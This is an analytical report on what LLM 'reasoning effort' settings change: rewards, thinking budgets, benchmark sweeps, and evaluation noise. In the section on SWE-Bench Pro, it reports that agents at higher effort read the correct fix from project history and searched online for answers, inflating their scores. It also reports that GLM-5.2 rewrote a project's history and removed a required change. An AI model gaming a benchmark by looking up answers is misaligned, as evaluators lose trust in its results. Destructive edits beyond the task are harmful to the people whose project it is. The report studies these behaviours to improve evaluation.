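Thinking Machines, a US company, built the most direct link between effort and cost. Users of its open-weight model Inkling set the effort as a number between 0 and 1, which goes into the system message. During reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines changed this number from sample to sample and changed the cost of each token along with it. The company doesn't give its formula. Raschka suggests that the reward was probably something like

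$$R = \text{correctness} - \lambda(e) \times \text{tokens}$$

where $e$ is the effort level and $\lambda(e)$ is the cost of one token at that level. Low effort has a high cost per token, and high effort a low one.

A simple model shows what a reward like this would teach. Suppose that the chance of solving a task after $t$ tokens of reasoning is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ (here $e$ is the mathematical constant). The number $\tau$ measures difficulty, since the chance of success reaches 63% after $\tau$ tokens. With correctness worth 1, the expected reward is

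$$1 - e^{-t/\tau} - \lambda t$$

More reasoning pays as long as the next token adds more to the chance of success than it costs. The best place to stop is where the two are equal, at $\frac{1}{\tau}e^{-t/\tau} = \lambda$, which gives

$$t = \tau \ln\frac{1}{\lambda\tau}$$

For example, the penalty could be 0.0001 per token at low effort, so that the reward for a correct answer offsets the penalty for 10,000 tokens. At high effort, the penalty could be 0.00001 per token.

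| Task | Effort | Cost per token (λ) | Best length in tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder (τ = 2,000) | low | 0.0001 | 3,219 | 80% |
| Harder (τ = 2,000) | high | 0.00001 | 7,824 | 98% |
| Easier (τ = 200) | low | 0.0001 | 782 | 98% |
| Easier (τ = 200) | high | 0.00001 | 1,243 | 99.8% |

The same change of label multiplies the tokens by 2.4 on the harder task and by 1.6 on the easier one. The cost per token fell tenfold, and neither ratio is close to ten. High effort adds 18 percentage points on the harder task and fewer than 2 on the easier one. Replacing some of a benchmark's easy questions with hard ones therefore raises both the apparent benefit of "high" and the apparent increase in tokens, even though the model and its effort levels stay the same.

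This is a teaching model, and no provider has published it as a formula. It assumes that the model being trained can determine a task's difficulty before starting, and that enough reasoning solves anything. It also fails on very hard tasks, because the best length is zero when $\lambda\tau$ is 1 or more. With τ = 20,000, the low setting would write no tokens while the high setting wrote about 32,000, and real models don't seem to behave like that on average. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of thinking in each task, measured tokens per question across many models and reasoning levels, and found that they rose roughly exponentially with difficulty, right up to the hardest questions. This supports the teaching model's relevant prediction that the number of tokens a level produces depends heavily on the task.

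A different reward would produce a different pattern. Suppose a developer used hard budgets, as Moonshot did, and created a lower level by halving every problem's budget. On tasks where the model used most of its original budget, the lower level would use about half as many tokens, whether the task was easy or difficult. An outsider who knows only the names of the levels can't tell which kind of reward produced them.

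Reinforcement learning can also change how much reasoning each token contains. During training, Inkling's reasoning became shorter and dropped grammatical words, while its final answers were unaffected. Thinking Machines says it did not aim for this style and that pressure for efficiency alone produced it. If a closed model changes in a similar way between versions, its token count can fall without any loss of reasoning.

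### Budgets imposed from outside

Some open-weight models also accept a thinking budget, which the surrounding software enforces. Unlike a token cap, it ends the reasoning but leaves the model room to answer. With Qwen3, the software stops the reasoning at the chosen length and inserts a sentence to the effect that the user has limited time and the model must give its solution now. The model then answers from the reasoning it has so far. The Qwen team did not explicitly train the model to do this, and reports that the ability emerged from teaching it both thinking and non-thinking modes.

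NVIDIA trained its models to answer from unfinished reasoning by cutting off examples of reasoning at random points and keeping the original answers. When the reasoning reaches the token budget, the software adds the marker that closes the reasoning block, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains. The limit isn't always exact. In *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the software stops at the next line break after the budget runs out and forces the reasoning closed if none appears within 500 tokens, so a budget of 1,000 tokens can produce 1,500 tokens of reasoning.

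Before NVIDIA added the shortened examples, Nano 2 often made up for a tight budget by writing more in its final answer. Anyone who counted only the reasoning tokens would have seen the model keep to its budget but missed the extra work in the answer. Evaluators of closed models can at least guard against this by comparing total output tokens as well as reasoning tokens.

A reasoning budget can even raise a score. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) compared runs with and without a reasoning budget of about 13,000 tokens, all under a total limit of 16,384 tokens. The budget raised the score on a test of visual mathematics from 80.3% to 82.8%, and on a test of video understanding from 67.5% to 70.3%. NVIDIA suggests that the budget may have cut short reasoning that was stuck in a loop. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two small Qwen models never stopped reasoning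 on some questions, and so never answered them. The evaluators imposed a budget of 32,000 tokens, which the report calls "generous but arbitrary". Without some limit, the scores would have been near zero, so the published scores depend partly on the budget the evaluators chose.

Nemotron 3 Ultra lets a user combine regular or medium effort with any reasoning budget, so "medium" alone does not fully describe a run. A closed provider could enforce a budget behind each effort level without telling anyone. The customer would see a complete answer and a plausible token count, but could not tell whether the model had finished reasoning or the software had stopped it.

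### How far this carries over to closed models

An API request doesn't show how the effort setting works. Cloudflare's *Inkling* documents a way to call the Inkling model that puts the effort in a field called output_config.effort, the same name Anthropic uses for Claude. Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models, offers Inkling with seven named levels from "none" to "max", a menu that looks to customers just like the ones for closed models. Thinking Machines trained the model with effort given as a number and published its benchmark scores at 0.99, so someone has to decide which number each name stands for.

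The best evidence about a closed model comes from Anthropic, which says it writes the resolved effort value into Claude's prompt. The setting is therefore at least partly an instruction, as in gpt-oss. Anthropic also says it automatically adds a special system prompt when thinking is active, so turning thinking on changes Claude's instructions as well as giving it room to reason. The *S1Arena-MM* result is a reason to take the change in instructions seriously.

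Anthropic's documentation includes a script that partly checks its account. The script shows that changing the effort between requests invalidates the prompt cache, which stores work already done on the opening part of a prompt. This is expected if the effort value is part of the text, but also if each level runs on different weights, because one model can't reuse another's stored work. So the result is consistent with Anthropic's account but doesn't show that only the text changes.

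OpenAI has made no equivalent statement about its closed models. It does say that it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those for o3, one of its closed models. Raschka presumes that the GPT-5 models also take their effort setting from the system prompt, though he acknowledges that this is an educated guess. The guess is reasonable, since a company is likely to reuse a method that works.

In August 2025 the programmer Willison (2025) showed in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* that GPT-5 knew the current date when he used it through the API, even when his own system prompt didn't mention it. OpenAI was evidently adding text that customers couldn't see. Willison also published what another user said was the full text, which ended with the line "Juice: 64". He suspected the wording was accurate but couldn't confirm it.

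A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API* gives a "juice" value for each effort level of GPT-5.1.

| Effort level | Reported "juice" value |
|---|---|
| none, or not set | 0 |
| low | 16 |
| medium | 64 |
| high | 256 |

These values come from user reports, and in July 2026 users reported that they had changed. Two details support the reports. The post gives an unset level the same value as "none", which agrees with Microsoft's documentation of GPT-5.1's default. The earlier value of 64 also fits, if it came from a request at GPT-5's default of medium. However, the second user may have known of the first report, and a model's account of its own instructions can be convincing but wrong. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* also identifies juice with reasoning effort, but introduces the idea with "I think".

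If the reports are right, OpenAI turned each effort level into a number and put it in the prompt, much as DeepSeek and Thinking Machines do. It is still unclear what the number measures. It is probably not a limit in tokens, because the sample usage record in OpenAI's documentation shows 1,024 reasoning tokens, four times the highest value in the table. The number is 16 at low effort and 256 at high, but that is not a good reason to think that high effort uses 16 times as much computation. If the penalty per token in the teaching model were inversely proportional to juice, starting from 0.0001 at low, a sixteenfold increase in juice would multiply the tokens by about 2.7 on the harder task and 1.7 on the easier one. OpenAI may have used some other relation.

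Open-weight models show that a line of text and suitable training are enough to produce what evaluators usually see, which is longer reasoning and higher scores at higher effort levels, by amounts that vary between tasks. The same pattern in a closed model is therefore not evidence of a larger model, parallel attempts or any other change on the server. It doesn't rule out such changes either, and in xAI's grok-4.20-multi-agent, effort does set the number of agents. Claude and the GPT models plausibly run the same weights in the same way at every level. This is the simplest explanation, but it remains an assumption.

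## Experiments that vary the effort setting

The direct way to learn what an effort setting does is to run the same tasks at several levels and compare the results. Sun and colleagues did this with eight models on four benchmarks, at a cost of about $14,000. Four of the models are closed (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5), and four have public weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash).

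In two of the benchmarks, the model answers each question in a single response. AIME 2026 has 30 mathematics problems, and each model made ten attempts at each problem at every effort level. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, with four attempts at each. The other two benchmarks test agents. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to real software projects. The researchers used 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of 11 projects. Agent runs are expensive, so each model attempted each agent task once per effort level.

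For each model and benchmark, the researchers kept the tasks, prompts and harness the same and changed only the effort level. They left out "max" for the closed models because of its price. Some of the fixed limits still favoured the lower levels, because expensive, slow runs are more likely to exceed them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passed the tests but cost more than $5 counted as a failure, and Terminal-Bench stops each task after a set time.

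All four closed models scored higher at xhigh than at low on the first three benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2026, low → xhigh | GPQA Diamond, low → xhigh | Terminal-Bench, low → xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% → 96.7% | 81.8% → 90.0% | 49.4% → 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.7% → 97.0% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 65.2% → 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.7% → 99.7% | 91.0% → 93.1% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3% → 97.3% | 78.8% → 90.0% | 57.3% → 75.3% |

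Raising the effort setting usually raises scores, especially for models with more room to improve. But Sonnet 5 scored higher with reasoning turned off ("none") than at low effort on both Terminal-Bench and AIME. On Terminal-Bench it scored 75.3% at "none", well above its score at low and level with its score at xhigh. On AIME it scored 79.7% at "none" and 72.3% at low.

The likely reason is how the researchers made their requests. For "none" they turned Claude's thinking off, and for the other levels they turned it on and sent an effort value. If they sent no effort value with "none", as their description suggests, Claude ran at its default effort, which Anthropic has set to medium or high on its other recent models. Effort affects everything Claude does, including how many steps it takes. Going from "none" to "low" would then have turned thinking on and lowered effort at the same time.

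### Tasks that a higher level loses

An average can rise while some tasks go from solved to failed. Sun and colleagues use the term "regression set" for the tasks that a model solves at a lower effort level but fails at a higher one. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high and 73 at xhigh, because it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high.

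It is tempting to conclude that the extra reasoning spoiled those eight, but a model that runs the same task twice at the same level can also succeed once and fail once. Suppose its chance of solving a task is $p$ at both levels. With one run at each, the chance of a success at the lower level and a failure at the higher one is

$$p(1-p)$$

which is a quarter when $p$ is one half. If Sol solves 26 of the tasks half the time at either level, and the rest always or never, it will lose 6.5 tasks and gain 6.5 on average, with no real difference between high and xhigh. The actual result of eight and five fits this well. If each of the 13 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 58% of the time.

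The researchers checked their results against published runs of another benchmark, DeepSWE, which has 113 long software tasks, each run four times at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run passed at the lower level and all four failed at the higher. All five models they examined still lost at least one task at every increase in effort. Going from high to xhigh, Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, and its total fell from 90 to 85.

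Four runs are much better than one for tasks the model usually solves, but the stricter rule mostly moves the false losses to harder tasks. If $q = (1-p)^4$ is the chance that all four runs fail, the chance of a false loss is $(1-q)q$. This is only 6% for a task the model solves half the time, but it rises to 25%, the maximum for single runs, for a task the model solves about one time in six.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the reversals persist "at rates comparable to chance", and they don't claim that higher effort lowers the odds of solving any particular task. They write in the abstract that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved". This is true of their runs, but readers could easily take it to mean that higher effort causes the failures. A second run at the lower level would also fail some of the tasks that the first one solved. To show that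 higher effort causes losses, an evaluator would have to find more reversals between two levels than between two sets of runs at the same level.

The DeepSWE runs are better evidence that effort helps. With two attempts, Luna solved 2.8% of the tasks at low effort and 70.6% at xhigh. Sol solved 59.6% at low and 79.9% at xhigh. These figures are averages over all pairs of runs, and chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large.

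Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if an outside check finds a failure. In their tests, this matched or beat a single run at the highest level for every model and benchmark, but it also allows the model a second attempt. On DeepSWE, Sol solved 76.8% of tasks with a low attempt followed by an xhigh one, at $3.80 per task, and 79.9% with two xhigh attempts, at $6.04. The recommended policy therefore costs less, but high effort is still the better choice for someone who only wants the task solved.

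### What the extra money buys

To compare costs fairly, Sun and colleagues included only tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On these tasks, the average cost at one level was up to 42 times the cost at the lowest. Most of the increases on agent tasks were smaller. From low to xhigh, Sol's cost rose by a factor of 2.5 on Terminal-Bench, 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro and 4.2 on DeepSWE. Luna's ratio of 13.6 on DeepSWE comes from only four tasks. Tasks that a model solves at every level are mostly easy, so the ratios may differ on hard tasks.

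On DeepSWE, input tokens made up 69% to 91% of the cost at every effort level, and reasoning tokens made up at most 15%, because the model processed the growing history again at every step. Luna cost more at "none" than at low because it made extra calls, which raised its input charge from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task. Reasoning tokens are therefore the smaller part of what the effort setting changes.

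Higher effort also made agents check their work more. The researchers had Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs, then counted the steps in which an agent planned a check, ran one or confirmed a result. On SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked more at their highest effort level, whether they passed a task at both levels or failed it at both, so the extra checking often made no difference to the outcome.

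Extra work can add new ways to fail, as one pair of Terminal-Bench runs illustrates. The task was to find API keys and other credentials in a software project's files and replace them with placeholders. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 checked its work more than it did at a lower level, but it also rewrote the project's stored history and removed a change that the test required it to keep, so it failed. Its run at the lower level passed. One pair of runs can't show that the effort level caused the failure.

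### Gains from finding the answer

The clearest change in method came on SWE-Bench Pro, where Sol read the correct fix in the project history far more often at xhigh than at low. The researchers' corrected version removes the project history and allows access only to approved sites for software packages. At xhigh, Sol failed eight tasks in the corrected version that it had solved in the original, and solved none that it had failed. All eight models, at their highest effort settings, scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version.

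The effect on the comparison between levels is even larger, as the researchers' scores for the four closed models show:

| Model | Original, low → xhigh | Gain in points | Corrected, low → xhigh | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 15.9 | 59.1% → 59.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 15.9 | 50.0% → 61.4% | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 45.5 | 47.7% → 56.8% | 9.1 |
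| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 25.0 | 56.8% → 50.0% | −6.8 |

For the closed models, the average gain from low to xhigh effort fell from about 26 points in the original version to about 3 in the corrected one. For the open-weight models, the average gain from the lowest reasoning level to the highest fell from about 26 points to 13. Most of the closed models' apparent gain from computation therefore came from access to the answer.

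These are single runs on 44 tasks, so the individual figures are rough. Luna scored higher at low effort in the corrected version than in the original, which is hard to explain except by chance. The corrected version may also slightly understate performance at high effort. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, against 9.1% at low, and the restrictions blocked these attempts. Some of its extra work therefore went into searches that couldn't succeed, and it might have used that work better if the model had been told they were blocked.

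The researchers found this by reading what the agents did. Nobody would have found it from scores and token counts, because both rose with the effort setting, as they would if the model had been thinking harder.

### Other sweeps with gains

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces where other AI models played their coworkers. It tested nine models at low effort and at a higher level, running each of 100 tasks three times. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.2% to 47.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 55.1% to 68.2% for OpenAI's Astra 6.2. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 percentage points, and none of these gains was statistically significant on its own. But all nine models improved, which would happen only once in 512 times if each model were as likely to get worse as better. Higher effort probably helped several of the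 seven, but too little for the test to detect in any single model.

The benefit of higher effort depended on the type of requirement. Each task listed things the agent must do and things it must not do, such as promising a customer something that only a manager can approve. Higher effort reduced failures to take required actions by 30%, but reduced prohibited actions by only 10%. A benchmark made mostly of prohibitions would therefore have shown much less benefit from the same setting.

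Models do especially badly at low effort on some tasks that need a long search. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), agents work through episodes of five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of episodes at its lowest effort level and all of them at its highest. In a harder variant, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. Its token use barely changed between levels, at about 1,600 tokens in the standard version. The researchers found that reasoning reduced the number of failed searches, so thinking more before each action can save as many tokens as it uses.

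Other sweeps found a gain only from low to medium effort. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analyzing particle-physics data and scores them against an expert's analysis. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 never scored more than 11% of the expert's result in three sessions. At medium, high and max, it averaged 36%, 49% and 38%. The three sessions at medium ranged from 8% to 89%, so the data are too noisy to rank the upper three levels. A session cost $69 at max and $34 at medium. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, found a similar pattern with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 18.3 at low, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high.

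### Why a sweep can find nothing

When scores don't change with effort, the tasks may be too easy to reveal an effect. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 5 rebuild old software at five effort levels. They first inspected the outgoing requests to make sure that the setting reached the API. On one task, the agent passed all 5 checks at every level, while the cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79. They had chosen a second task because the agent had passed only 29 of its 31 checks, which seemed to leave room for improvement. But the two failures were caused by faulty checks, and once these were fixed, the agent passed all 31 at every level. The researchers rightly don't conclude from these results that effort has no effect.

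In a less extreme case, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) asked models to decide which meaning of a word a sentence uses. GPT-5.5 scored 95.0% at low effort and 95.6% at xhigh, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. GPT-5.5 had hardly any room to improve on this test, so its small gain doesn't show that effort does little for it in general.

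Tasks can also be hard in ways that more reasoning doesn't address. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require close inspection of images. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from "none" to "xhigh" made it nearly a hundred times as expensive per question, and its score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine. The researchers found that models fail to get the right evidence from the image. If a model miscounts objects, more reasoning won't correct the count unless the model looks again.

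Another possibility is that the model hardly did any more work at the higher level. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma et al., 2026) had agents sort scattered records into folders, and compared medium and high effort for GPT-5.6 Terra on 150 tasks. High effort changed the average score by −1.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.0 to +0.7. This is reasonably strong evidence that switching Terra from medium to high doesn't help on this test. But high effort used only 12% more tokens, so the result provides very little evidence about what doubling the computation would do.

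The same problem affects an older and more striking result. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning settings across 36 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Its abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, and Sun and colleagues repeat this. The body of the paper reports a weaker result, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of the 36. Because the 21 include ties and accuracy rose in the other 15, the count gives little reason to think that higher effort lowered accuracy.

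The higher setting also allowed only a modest amount of reasoning. Three of the four models were Claude models from 2025, which Kapoor and colleagues ran with reasoning off and at "high". LiteLLM, the intermediary software, converted "high" to a budget of 4,096 tokens, the same budget that UK AISI's Inspect uses for "low" on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment mostly measured how a small reasoning budget affects an agent, on models that are now several generations old.

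### Limits that stop the higher level

*CLASHarness* gives the clearest example of a harness limit determining the result. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the only model that did clearly worse at high effort, reached the 20-step limit on 39% of tasks at low effort and 89% at high effort, often because it repeated commands or reread files.

The researchers then raised the limit and ran the model at high effort again. Its score rose from 3.0% at 20 steps to 10.0% at 30 and 13.0% at 40, close to the 13.5% it had scored at low effort with 20 steps. It still ran out of steps on 44% of tasks, so a higher limit might have raised the score further. The researchers didn't repeat the low-effort runs with 40 steps. Those scores would probably have improved too, so it isn't clear which effort level would have scored higher. But the limit caused a large part of the drop at high effort, so an evaluator who set a higher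 one could have reported a much smaller drop.

Step limits also affect comparisons between models at the same effort level. At high effort with 20 steps, Gemini 3.7 Flash beat the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash by 20.3% to 12.8%. With 40 steps, the newer model led slightly, by 29.2% to 27.2%. Claude Opus 5, which almost never reached the limit, gained only 1.8 points from the extra steps.

*CLASHarness* also shows why comparing scores and token counts across models can't establish what more reasoning tokens would do for any one model. Among the ten closed models at high effort, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of about −0.7. But when the researchers raised each model's effort separately, only one of the ten scored lower. Weaker models may reason at greater length, which would explain the correlation.

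The size of the context window can also be a limit, because longer reasoning fills it sooner. In *Argo-Bench*, 65 runs filled the window, all of them from Qwen 3.8 Max, which had the shortest one. The model's score dropped from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high effort, though the paper notes that chance could explain a drop of this size.

### Tokens, steps and methods

Each of these experiments measures the effect of a label in one harness, and that effect is a mixture of longer reasoning, more steps and different methods. *CoworkerBench* reports enough detail to see how much the mixture varies:

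| Model | Levels | Reasoning tokens per run | Model calls per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low → max | 751 → 42,737 | 16 → 47 | 20.2% → 47.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low → max | 2,571 → 71,745 | 18 → 67 | 48.7% → 57.3% |
| Astra 6.2 | low → max | 6 → 9,637 | 22 → 53 | 55.1% → 68.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | low → high | 11,101 → 41,299 | 36 → 37 | 48.0% → 55.3% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 | low → max | 11,666 → 25,676 | 37 → 44 | 16.0% → 17.7% |

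At the higher effort level, Opus 5.5 used 57 times as many reasoning tokens and made three times as many calls. DeepSeek 4.1 used about twice as much reasoning and made slightly more calls. DeepSeek used more reasoning at low effort than Astra 6.2 did at max effort. Barres and colleagues found that the models whose reasoning grew most also improved most. This is consistent with computation causing the gains, but most models also made more calls as their reasoning grew, so the extra steps could explain much of the improvement.

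Gemini 4 Carbon comes closest to separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of calls, because its calls hardly changed while its reasoning nearly quadrupled. Its gain of about 7 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Its average reasoning at low effort is also misleading. The usage records showed no reasoning tokens in 179 of 300 runs, so the other 121 must have averaged about 27,500 tokens. If those records are right, the low setting mostly affects whether the model reasons in a given run, and has less effect on how long it reasons once it starts.

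An evaluator can block the ways a higher effort setting might raise a score, one at a time, and measure how much of the gain remains. Sun and colleagues did this for one method by removing the project history, and *CLASHarness* did it for steps by raising the limit. Barres and colleagues similarly reran tasks with a two-hour limit when Opus 5.5 at max or Astra 6 had run out of time after one hour. Reasoning tokens are harder to isolate on closed models now that the main providers have replaced token budgets with named levels.

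Tokens and steps can move in opposite directions when the effort setting changes. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models at default and high effort. At high effort, five models scored 2.7 to 5.7 points higher, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 3.7 points lower. The researchers looked at 28 tasks in which a good teammate would notice a problem that nobody had been asked to fix. Kimi could solve all 28 alone at either setting. As part of a team, it passed 52% of runs at default effort and 27% at high effort.

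At high effort, Kimi wrote 26% more output tokens per run but made 54 tool calls on these tasks instead of 89. It concentrated on its assigned work and read less of the shared files, which contained the problem, and its result was worse. High effort therefore meant more work when measured in tokens but less when measured in tool calls.

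## Two requests that should have been the same

A gap between two effort levels means little until the evaluator knows how large a gap appears when nothing has changed. An A/A comparison measures this by running two conditions believed to be identical and analysing them as if they were different. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) came close to running one by sending Claude Sonnet 5 the same problems with effort set to high and with the setting left out. Sonnet 5's default is high, and Anthropic says that leaving the setting out gives "exactly the same behavior" as sending the default, but the requests marked "high" cost 15% more.

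Moon's study is about what customers get for their money, and it treats each distinct form of request as a separate "contract". It wasn't planned as an A/A comparison. The abstract doesn't mention that high is the default, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that high effort costs 15% more than some lower level, for no clear gain in accuracy. Moon warns readers not to infer that high effort "buys nothing", but the warning could be stronger. If the documentation is right, both sets of requests ran at high effort, so the experiment provides no evidence about the benefits of high effort over lower levels.

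### The experiment

Moon used the 30 problems of AIME 2026, which a program can grade because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Moon sent each problem to Sonnet 5 five times with effort set to "high" and five times with no effort setting, for 150 calls of each kind. All the calls ran in one session on July 18, 2026, with the same prompt and a cap of 64,000 tokens. Each call was a separate request that included nothing from earlier ones.

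Moon fixed the prompt, the grading program, the categories for failed answers and the statistical analysis before looking at any results. Cost and accuracy can be summarised in many reasonable ways, and a researcher who has already seen the data may be tempted to pick the one that gives the most interesting answer. The total cost included wrong answers and failures, since a customer pays for those too.

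Moon calculated the margins of error by resampling the problems. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew 30 problems at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between the two kinds of request using every call on the drawn problems. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

| | "High" sent | Effort left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 | 137 of 150 |
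| Mean cost per call | $0.08029 | $0.06998 |
| Median cost per call | $0.04169 | $0.04093 |
| Calls with reasoning tokens | 141 | 140 |
| Median reasoning tokens in those calls | 3,359 | 3,133.5 |

The mean cost was $0.01031 higher with "high" (95% interval: $0.00204 to $0.01974). Accuracy was 1.33 percentage points higher (interval: −2.67 to +4.67). Moon therefore detected a difference in cost but not in accuracy. The comparison of reasoning tokens was not in the frozen plan and has no interval.

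### A few long answers

The median costs differ by less than a tenth of a cent, so most of the gap in the means comes from the most expensive answers. Seven answers with "high" used at least half of the token cap, compared with four without the setting. At Anthropic's price of $10 per million output tokens, an answer of that length costs at least $0.32. Three extra answers like that are enough to account for more than half of the difference in mean cost. If each of the 11 long answers were equally likely to come from either group, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would occur about 55% of the time.

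One call on problem 11 had an especially large influence. Without the setting, Sonnet 5 got this problem wrong all five times, at a cost of $0.000648 each, which pays for at most 64 output tokens. With "high" it also gave cheap wrong answers, but once it worked the problem through at length and got it right, for $0.391888, or about 39,000 tokens. If that call had been as cheap as the others, the mean cost with "high" would have been lower by

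$$\frac{0.391888 - 0.000648}{150} \approx \$0.0026$$

which is about a quarter of the whole difference. If the two kinds of request really are identical, the long answer was just as likely to turn up among the calls without the setting. The difference would then have been $0.0051, half of what Moon found.

A rough calculation from the published interval suggests that without this call its lower end would be about zero instead of $0.002. The call still belongs in the data, because it produced a correct answer and somebody paid for it. But a finding that depends this much on one answer in 300 needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

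### Why identical requests get different answers

Identical requests can get different answers mainly because the software deliberately picks tokens at random. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most likely token. They can't do this with Sonnet 5, because Anthropic's API returns an error for any request that sets the temperature.

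Lowering the temperature isn't a good fix for differences between repeated runs, even where the provider allows it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose a model normally gets one two-choice question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it gets the first right every time and the second wrong every time. The repeated runs now agree, but the score depends more on which questions happened to be on the test.

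Temperature 0 also does not make the answers of a shared service fully repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. The numbers behind one customer's answer therefore depend on how busy the server is.

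Usually the effect is too small to matter, but sometimes two candidate tokens are almost equally likely and the rounding determines which one is chosen. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software rewritten so that the batch size doesn't change the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

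*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or type of processors, can change a model's responses. A small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. Reasoning models are more prone to this because they write more tokens before they answer.

A server's earlier work can also affect its output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 multi-step tasks at temperature 0, one request at a time, on two programs for serving open-weight models. Repeated runs matched in every token when the prompt cache was off. Turning the cache on changed the course of between 36% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the configuration. On school mathematics problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable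 change in overall accuracy.

Outsiders can see some of this in closed models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, and the returned token probabilities fluctuated between identical requests.

This noise can also be small. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 short tool-calling tasks ten times at temperature 0 on two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only one to four of the 150 tasks switched between right and wrong across the ten runs. But Gemini averaged 189 reasoning tokens per call on these tasks, while Sonnet 5, which used random sampling, typically wrote more than 3,000 on Moon's problems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a noise estimate from one kind of task applies to another.

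### Four explanations for one difference

Moon's cost difference could be due to chance. Based on the width of the interval, a gap this large in either direction would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real difference. That figure is probably too low, because resampling intervals are less reliable with only 30 problems and a few very expensive answers. Moon acknowledges this limitation.

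The difference could come from the order of the requests. In all 150 pairs, the call with "high" went into the queue before the call without a setting. Moon sent the first 20 pairs one call at a time and the rest with up to three requests in progress at once. If Anthropic's servers reuse work when the same problem arrives again, the second call in each pair might run slightly differently. *Same Request, Different Answer* shows that such reuse can change answers on other software, but not that it makes them shorter or cheaper. Moon's data can't be used to separate any effect of going first from an effect of "high".

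Conditions on the service may also have changed during the session. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave the same version of GPT-4o one physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found repeating patterns that explained about 20% of the variation in the average score, with a swing of 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that the provider may save resources when its servers are busy, but they had no data on OpenAI's load. The evidence for a daily rhythm is also indirect, because they found no peak at 24 hours and inferred the rhythm from peaks at about 21 and 31 hours.

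A slow cycle like this would be a serious problem for an evaluator who ran low effort on Monday and high effort on Saturday. It is less likely to explain Moon's result, because the two kinds of call were mixed in one session. Only something that changed within minutes, or happened to coincide with the expensive calls, could have affected one kind much more than the other.

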